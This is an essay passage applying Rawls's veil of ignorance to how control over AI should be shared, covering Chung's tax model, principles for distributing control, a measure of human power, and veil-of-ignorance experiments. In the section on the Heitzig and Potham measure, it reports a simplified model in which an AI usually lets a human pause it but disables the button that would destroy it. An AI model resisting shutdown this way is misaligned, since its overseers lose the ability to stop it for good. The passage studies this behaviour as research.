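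Even if control over AI starts out equally shared, it might not stay that way if people can sell their shares freely. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for part of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggested letting people stake only a limited part of their future resources in early deals, perhaps 10 per cent.

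### Chung's case for utilitarianism

All of these arguments assume that the arrangement with the most total wealth or well-being may leave some people worse off. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, argued that utilitarianism can leave everyone better off than Rawls's principles. In that case, the parties could choose utilitarianism without using maximin or probabilities, because it is irrational to refuse an option that is better for you whoever you turn out to be.

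Chung modelled a society with two groups, one of which is more productive and earns β times as much per hour of work as the other. Everyone's well-being is the square root of their income plus their leisure. The government taxes the more productive group and gives the money to the other, and everyone decides how much to work in response. The utilitarian tax rate maximises total well-being, while the Rawlsian rate is meant to maximise the lowest income.

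In this model, the Rawlsian rate is (β − 1)/β, twice the utilitarian rate. High taxes discourage the productive group from working, so there is less to redistribute. Chung calculated that when β is above 3, this effect is so strong that even the less productive group does better under the lower, utilitarian rate. He thought real societies probably met this condition. In the United States, for example, the richest fifth had an average income 9.4 times that of the poorest fifth.

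Chung's result, however, relies on people working a negative number of hours. The less productive group's working time in his model is [1 − β²*t*(1 − *t*)]/4, where *t* is the tax rate. If β is 3, the utilitarian rate is one third and the formula gives −¼. The group then has more leisure than the time available, and the model counts the extra leisure as well-being. The next table shows the results for β = 5, first with Chung's formulas and then with working time no lower than zero. It leaves out the fixed amount of available time, which would add the same amount to every figure.

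| Version | Tax rate | Well-being of the more productive | Well-being of the less productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung's formulas, utilitarian | 40% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Chung's formulas, Rawlsian | 80% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| No negative hours, utilitarian | 28% | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| No negative hours, Rawlsian | 50% | 0.63 | 1.25 |

With the correction, the less productive group stops working and lives on the transfers. The Rawlsian tax rate is then 50 per cent, because that rate raises the most money for them. The utilitarian rate leaves them worse off, so the familiar conflict between the two principles returns.

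A different model might still support Chung's general point, since very high taxes can harm the people they are meant to help. But in that case the difference principle would also favour lower taxes. Chung replied that a society that publicly aims to maximise total well-being is utilitarian, whatever its effect on the worst-off. This distinction matters when the parties are choosing between principles, but when they are choosing who controls AI, they can adopt any arrangement that is better for everyone without deciding which principle justifies it.

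Chung's argument depends on workers responding to taxes by choosing more leisure. That response would matter less if AI did most of the work, but a very high tax on the AI's owners could still reduce total wealth by discouraging them from building more of it. The parties would need to know how large this effect was, which they could not learn from Chung's model of labour.

The model also gives no weight to power. Its government can tax the productive group at whatever rate the chosen principle recommends, and that group can respond only by working less. A ruler with sole control of AI could refuse to pay, or set the rate at zero. The model gives no separate weight to the basic liberties either. Chung counted leisure as a kind of freedom, and as something people need in order to use their liberties, but a subject with plenty of free time may still not be allowed to criticise the ruler.

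Concentrated control would be better for everyone in the example only if the ruler were certain to rule well and the parties cared about nothing but wealth. Everybody would then have at least 100 instead of 40, and even the maximin rule would select concentrated control. If there were any chance of a bad ruler, a party might end up with 5, and Chung's argument would no longer apply.

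## How much control each person would be guaranteed

Parties who reject concentrated control still have to decide how to divide it. Every citizen could vote on each major decision about AI, or an elected committee could make all the decisions while courts and a legislature oversaw it. Both arrangements disperse control, but an ordinary citizen has far more say in the first.

### Four principles for sharing control

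Rawls never discussed how to share control over AI. His work on income and political rights suggests four principles that the parties might compare:

1. Equal control: everyone has the same say in decisions about AI.
2. Justified inequality: some people may have more control than others if this gives those with the least control more than they would otherwise have.
3. A fair minimum: everyone has a secure and effective say, modelled on what Rawls called the fair value of the political liberties. Ordinary politics settles the rest.
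4. A minimum with the highest average wealth: everyone has that same say, and society otherwise uses AI to make people as rich as possible on average.

| Principle | Government | Company | Ordinary citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal control | Must put major decisions about AI to a vote of all citizens | May build AI only on the public's instructions | Has the same say as a minister or a company director |
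| Justified inequality | May give officials special authority if this increases the control of those with least | May direct its own AI on the same condition | May have less say than an official, but only if the difference works in the citizen's favour |
| Fair minimum | May hold wide powers over AI if citizens can remove it and money cannot buy influence over it | May run its business and keep its profits, but not use wealth or AI to dominate politics | Has a fair chance to influence decisions, stand for office and challenge officials in court |
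| Minimum with the highest average wealth | Must protect the same minimum, then choose the policy that makes people richest on average | May gain far more control than other people if this raises average wealth and leaves the minimum intact | Has the same fair chance, but no claim to more |

Equal control is hard to put into practice because developers make many technical decisions every day, and citizens could not vote on them all. Rawls's parties also feel no envy, so they have no reason to insist on equality if an unequal arrangement gives everyone more control.

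Giving one person authority over others can increase everyone's control if it makes them less likely to lose control altogether. Suppose that citizens who share control equally have a 30 per cent chance of losing it to a company that ignores their votes, and that an inspector with the authority to shut down any laboratory would lower the chance to 5 per cent. The inspector would have more control than anyone else, but each citizen's vote would be 95 per cent likely to keep counting, instead of 70 per cent. This inequality would benefit those with the least control, provided that they could dismiss the inspector.

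Anyone who wants emergency powers can make the same argument, so it matters who judges it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that Rawls kept the difference principle out of the constitution, which means that courts could not use it to overrule economic policy. If the rule permitting justified inequality were also left out, legislators would decide whether their own extra control was good for everybody else. A fair minimum could be a constitutional right, as the social minimum is in Rawls's later work, and courts could enforce it.

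Justified inequality compares people's control, not their wealth. Rawls had a more general principle for societies too poor or troubled to give liberty priority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it allows unequal shares of any primary good, including liberty, if the least favoured gain. A ruler could try to satisfy that principle by making subjects rich enough to compensate for their lack of a vote, but the version in the table rules this out.

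A company's duties under the principles depend on whether companies belong to the basic structure of society. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute between those who include only institutions with legal power to coerce people and those who include any institution with profound enough effects. On the narrower view, the principles apply to the laws, and a company only has to obey those laws. On the broader view, the company might have to change how it makes decisions, for example by giving the public seats on its board.

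### The fair value of the political liberties

People with equal political rights can have very unequal influence. A rich person and a poor person each have one vote, but only the rich one can pay for a campaign. Rawls therefore argued in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* that the political liberties should be worth roughly the same to everyone, whatever their wealth or class, so that all citizens have a fair opportunity to hold office and influence elections. He suggested measures such as public funding of campaigns and limits on contributions.

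Rawls gave this guarantee only to the political liberties. To make religious freedom equally valuable to everyone, a society might have to spend more on believers whose faith requires distant pilgrimages than on those who worship near home, and he thought this would divide people. In politics, however, when one group gains influence over an election, others lose it, so people with more money can combine to shut out the rest.

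The same reasoning applies to control over AI. If a company kept its strongest model to itself and used it to plan campaigns and draft laws, other citizens could still vote, but their votes would have less effect. No fixed amount of control is enough if someone else's influence can grow without limit. A fair minimum therefore has to be set relative to what others have, and in politics it comes close to equality. Outside politics it leaves room for large differences. A company could decide which products to develop, and a regulator could have authority that citizens lack, as long as citizens had roughly equal influence over who regulates and by what rules.

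Rawls doubted that a welfare state could protect fair value while a few people owned most of the productive wealth. He preferred market socialism or what he called a property-owning democracy, in which ownership is widespread and workers have more control over their workplaces. The philosopher William Edmundson has argued that fair value cannot last even in a property-owning democracy. Widespread ownership of AI companies would increase people's control only if their shares carried votes, and Anthropic's Class N shares generally do not.

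### Why the maximin rule does not settle the choice

Providing a minimum and then raising average wealth is close to a principle that Rawls called restricted utility. That principle protects the basic liberties, fair opportunities and a social minimum, and then maximizes average utility. The minimum might be a third of the median income or enough to meet basic needs. Rawls thought that capitalist welfare states roughly follow this principle.

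Suppose the social minimum is 40, and two policies protect everyone's liberties equally well. One gives the poorer half of the population 60 each and the richer half 100 each, for an average of 80. The other gives the two halves 45 and 140, for an average of 92.5. The first policy is better under the difference principle, but the second is better under restricted utility if utility rises in proportion to wealth.

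A party who applied the maximin rule mechanically would choose the first policy, because 60 is more than 45. But someone with 45 has secure liberties and more than the social minimum, which is an acceptable outcome, so Rawls's third condition is not met. Rawls conceded that mixed principles of this kind are "much more difficult to argue against" than plain utilitarianism.

He therefore relied on other arguments. One was that the difference principle respects reciprocity, since the better-off never gain at the expense of the worse-off, whereas the second policy takes 15 from each poorer person so that each richer person can have 40 more. Another concerned self-respect. Rawls feared that restricted utility would produce an underclass who live on welfare, feel left out of society and take no part in politics. He also argued that restricted utility would be less stable, because people whom the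 system neglects may put up with it out of hopelessness but will not support it as just. Finally, he argued that restricted utility sets no definite standard for the minimum, so the better-off will keep trying to reduce it.

One could reply that the parties are self-interested, so they have no direct reason to care about reciprocity, and that a party who ends up with 45 is only moderately worse off than one with 60. Rawls answered that the parties do care about their self-respect and about whether they could willingly support their society's institutions. His case therefore depends on a conjecture about how people react to being neglected. Poor people take less part in politics in many rich countries, but this may be for reasons other than neglect, such as lack of time, and it is uncertain whether the difference principle would bring them back.

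### Whether his other arguments extend to control

Reciprocity is a stronger objection to unequal control than to unequal wealth. If a company gains political control by taking it from citizens, a rise in average wealth does not give them that control back. Exceptions such as the inspector have to protect control that people would otherwise lose.

The argument from self-respect also applies to control over AI. Rawls thought that without equal political liberties, a class of citizens would become passive and depend on others to protect their rights. People with modest incomes can still regard themselves as anyone's equal, but this is harder if the constitution gives their opinions less weight. A fair minimum of control is enough to prevent that harm to self-respect. Few people feel degraded because they have no say in what a car company makes, so self-respect gives little reason to equalise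 control over every commercial use of AI.

Stability is also a concern, because citizens who lose part of their control have less power to resist the next loss, whereas those who lose part of their income can vote to restore it. Citizens who give up on politics also stop defending the minimum. This is a reason to define the minimum as roughly equal influence rather than "enough" influence, which the people who already had most of the influence could constantly renegotiate.

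These arguments are strong against letting a company acquire political power to raise average wealth, but much weaker against letting it direct its own commercial research. With transformative AI, commercial research and political power may be hard to keep separate, since a system that can design medicines might also be able to plan a coup.

### Measuring power across a population

To apply any of these principles precisely, people would need a way to compare distributions of control. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposed a measure of human power for use as an objective for AI systems. It defined a person's power by how many different goals that person could achieve, regardless of which goals the person actually has. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of *N* goals has log₂ *N* bits of power, so a choice between two goals is 1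 bit and a choice among 16 is 4 bits. Goals that the person might fail to achieve count for less.

The main axioms for combining individuals' power into a total are:

- Anonymity: it does not matter who holds which amount of power.
- Monotonicity: if one person gains power and nobody loses any, the total rises.
- Independence: people whose power is the same in two situations do not affect which situation ranks higher.
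- Disempowerment focus: adding an all-powerful person to the population does not change the total.
- Inequality aversion: moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as it does not reverse their order.
- Limited trade-off: no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who started with equal power.

Together with two technical axioms, these lead to a formula that divides 1 by *N* raised to the power ξ for each person, adds up the results, takes the base-2 logarithm of the total and reverses its sign. The exponent ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the degree of aversion to inequality.

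Suppose ξ is 1 and two people can each achieve any of 16 goals. The reciprocals of their goal counts add up to 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, so their total power is 3 bits. If one person can instead achieve 128 goals and the other only 2, their average power is still 4 bits, but the total falls to about 0.98 bits. The total cannot rise above 1 bit while one person can achieve only two goals, however many the other can achieve.

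Heitzig and Potham proved that a high enough ξ protects a person's last choice against almost any gain to others. If ξ is 10 in a society of 1,000 people with two options each, taking away one person's choice lowers the total even if the other 999 become all-powerful. As ξ increases, the ranking depends increasingly on whoever has the least power, which brings the measure close to justified inequality.

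The measure assesses each person's chances by averaging over all the goals that other people might have, without using anyone's actual goals. If a benevolent ruler whom nobody can remove could have had cruel goals, the subjects' power would therefore not look secure. This is close to the view that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will.

But the measure leaves out much of what control means. Heitzig and Potham did not examine a person's power over other people's power. They acknowledged that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defended it by appeal to minimal individual rights. In one of their simplified models, an AI system that pursues this goal usually lets a human pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would take away the power it gives people. A society that used such a system to keep human power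 equal would give up part of its control over AI, the authority to decide when to stop it for good.

### Experiments on sharing income

Researchers have also put real people behind a partial veil of ignorance. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income. The students first studied four principles, passed a test on them and practised on examples. The next table summarises one example, with five income classes in each possible distribution. The averages are calculated as if the classes were equally large.

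| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income | Highest income | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $21,600 | $32,000 | Highest average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 between top and bottom |
| 3 | $14,000 | $21,200 | $31,000 | Highest average with a floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $18,200 | $21,000 | Highest minimum, as the difference principle requires |

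Each group then discussed the principles, usually for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters used the chosen principle to select a distribution and randomly assigned each student to an income class. In some versions, the students instead earned money in a task they knew nothing about when they chose the principle. The students did not know which distributions were available, so they could not calculate their expected earnings.

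Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about 78 per cent chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten groups chose to maximise the average with no floor, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. The floor was the most popular choice in Canada, the United States and communist Poland, although Polish groups set it at almost $20,000 on average and North American groups at about $11,000. One student wanted to see that "everyone at least has the basic things" and did not much care what happened after that. Others worried that a high floor would discourage people from working.

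These groups chose something close to restricted utility. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quoted the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought Rawls's arguments for maximin really support insurance against disaster. People insure a house because they could not afford to lose it, but they do not give up every other advantage to make the worst case slightly better. In the table, moving from distribution 4 to distribution 3 costs the lowest class $1,000 and raises the average by $3,000. Hare's point applies to AI too, because a fair minimum would insure people against tyranny without requiring them to maximise the control of whoever has least.

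But the stakes were very small, since students received $1 for every $10,000 of income in the tables. Teng, Wang and Yang argued in *Justice, What Money Can Buy* that such payments are hardly primary goods, because nobody's future depends on them. They designed an experiment in which a low share had later consequences.

Students in Taiwan chose how to divide money between two people before learning which one they would be. The options ran from 240 for one and nothing for the other to 80 for each. Everyone then earned more by moving sliders on a screen to an exact position. Seeing a numerical scale raised the average number of completed sliders from about 6 to 13. In one version, only people who had received at least 75 could see the scale, so the equal division was the only one that guaranteed both people access to it.

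When everyone could see the scale, 14 per cent of students (10 of 70) chose the equal division, compared with 54 per cent (33 of 61) when the scale required at least 75. This suggests that people protect the worst-off position much more when it lacks something they will need later. Control over AI might be one such need, since people who lose it may be unable to defend their income or rights.

The result does not show that the students used the maximin rule, because two thirds of those who chose the equal division were also maximising their expected utility. The most unequal division had an expected payment of 120, against 80 for the equal one. But each completed slider paid 30, and the equal division removed a 50 per cent chance of working without the scale. The equal division therefore had the higher expected value for anyone who could complete at least three more sliders with the scale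 than without it, since the expected gain of 3 × 30 × 0.5 = 45 exceeded the 40 they gave up.

In a later version, Teng and colleagues removed the threshold and let students divide only the margin of error allowed in the task. The equal division was chosen by 35 per cent of these students, compared with 21 per cent of those who divided only money. The difference could fairly easily be due to chance.

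### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies in which participants chose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant harvested trees for money in a group of four, whose other three members were really computer programs. Some fields were dense and others sparse. The assistant could either help those in the worst fields or maximize the total harvest by helping those in the best fields. Some participants chose behind the veil, before learning which field they had, while others already knew.

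An odds ratio of 2 in the table means the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were twice as high behind the veil.

| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with a larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No clear effect |

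The larger studies give better estimates, and the figure of 9.3 is very uncertain. Study 5 showed no clear effect, which suggests that the wording matters. People may need to read that a principle helps the disadvantaged before the veil changes their choice.

The researchers also tested whether people would keep to their principle once it stopped serving their interests. In study 2, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited, moved to a better field where the other principle would have given them more. Of those who had chosen behind the veil, 66 per cent kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. This gives some support to Rawls's hope that people will honour an agreement they made impartially, though the second choice was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping their principle.

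In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness among their reasons explained about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk explained only 6.5 per cent. Caution about their own prospects, which the maximin rule is about, seems to have mattered less than concern for the group.

Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, so someone who wanted both a floor and a high average, as most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did, could not choose that combination. The researchers suggested testing mixed principles later. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), they called their study "only a part of the puzzle" and hoped to see it repeated with other uses of AI and in more cultures.

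In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents also favoured maximising the average while guaranteeing a floor, and more uniformly than people did. Their judgements varied with the underlying model and the language that described their characters. These results are useful to know before letting AI agents negotiate for people, but they are poor evidence of what Rawls's parties would choose, because the models were probably trained on text about Rawls and the original experiment.

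### Why real choices are limited evidence

Unlike Rawls's parties, real participants know their talents, values and attitude to risk, and one student in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments opposed redistribution because he expected to earn a lot later in life. Participants also risk only a few dollars for an hour or so, while Rawls's parties risk their liberties for life. People who accept a principle when a small payment is at stake might judge it very differently if the worst outcome were permanent subjection.

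Frohlich and Oppenheimer preferred experiments with real groups because they thought a lone philosopher cannot foresee how people with different experiences will persuade one another. That would explain why Rawls and Harsanyi reached opposite conclusions from the same starting point. Their experiments show that people can agree on a principle fairly easily. But Rawls claimed to know what the parties had good reason to choose, and a majority of real people can choose badly. The experiments are better evidence for his claims about psychology, such as whether people will stand by what they agreed.

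A more important limitation for AI is that all these experiments distributed money, useful tools or an assistant's help, and none asked people to share out authority. In the harvesting studies, one participant chose the AI's principle for the whole group, and nobody else could object. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had some groups choose a principle unanimously and others by majority vote, and they imposed a principle on others, but the students did not choose among these procedures.

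In a closer test, members of a group would decide, before learning their roles, whether one of them could set the rules for later rounds, take the others' earnings and refuse to step down. Some groups might accept a powerful leader in return for higher average earnings, and others might insist on a right to remove the leader. Even this test would be imperfect, because everyone could go home when the session ended.
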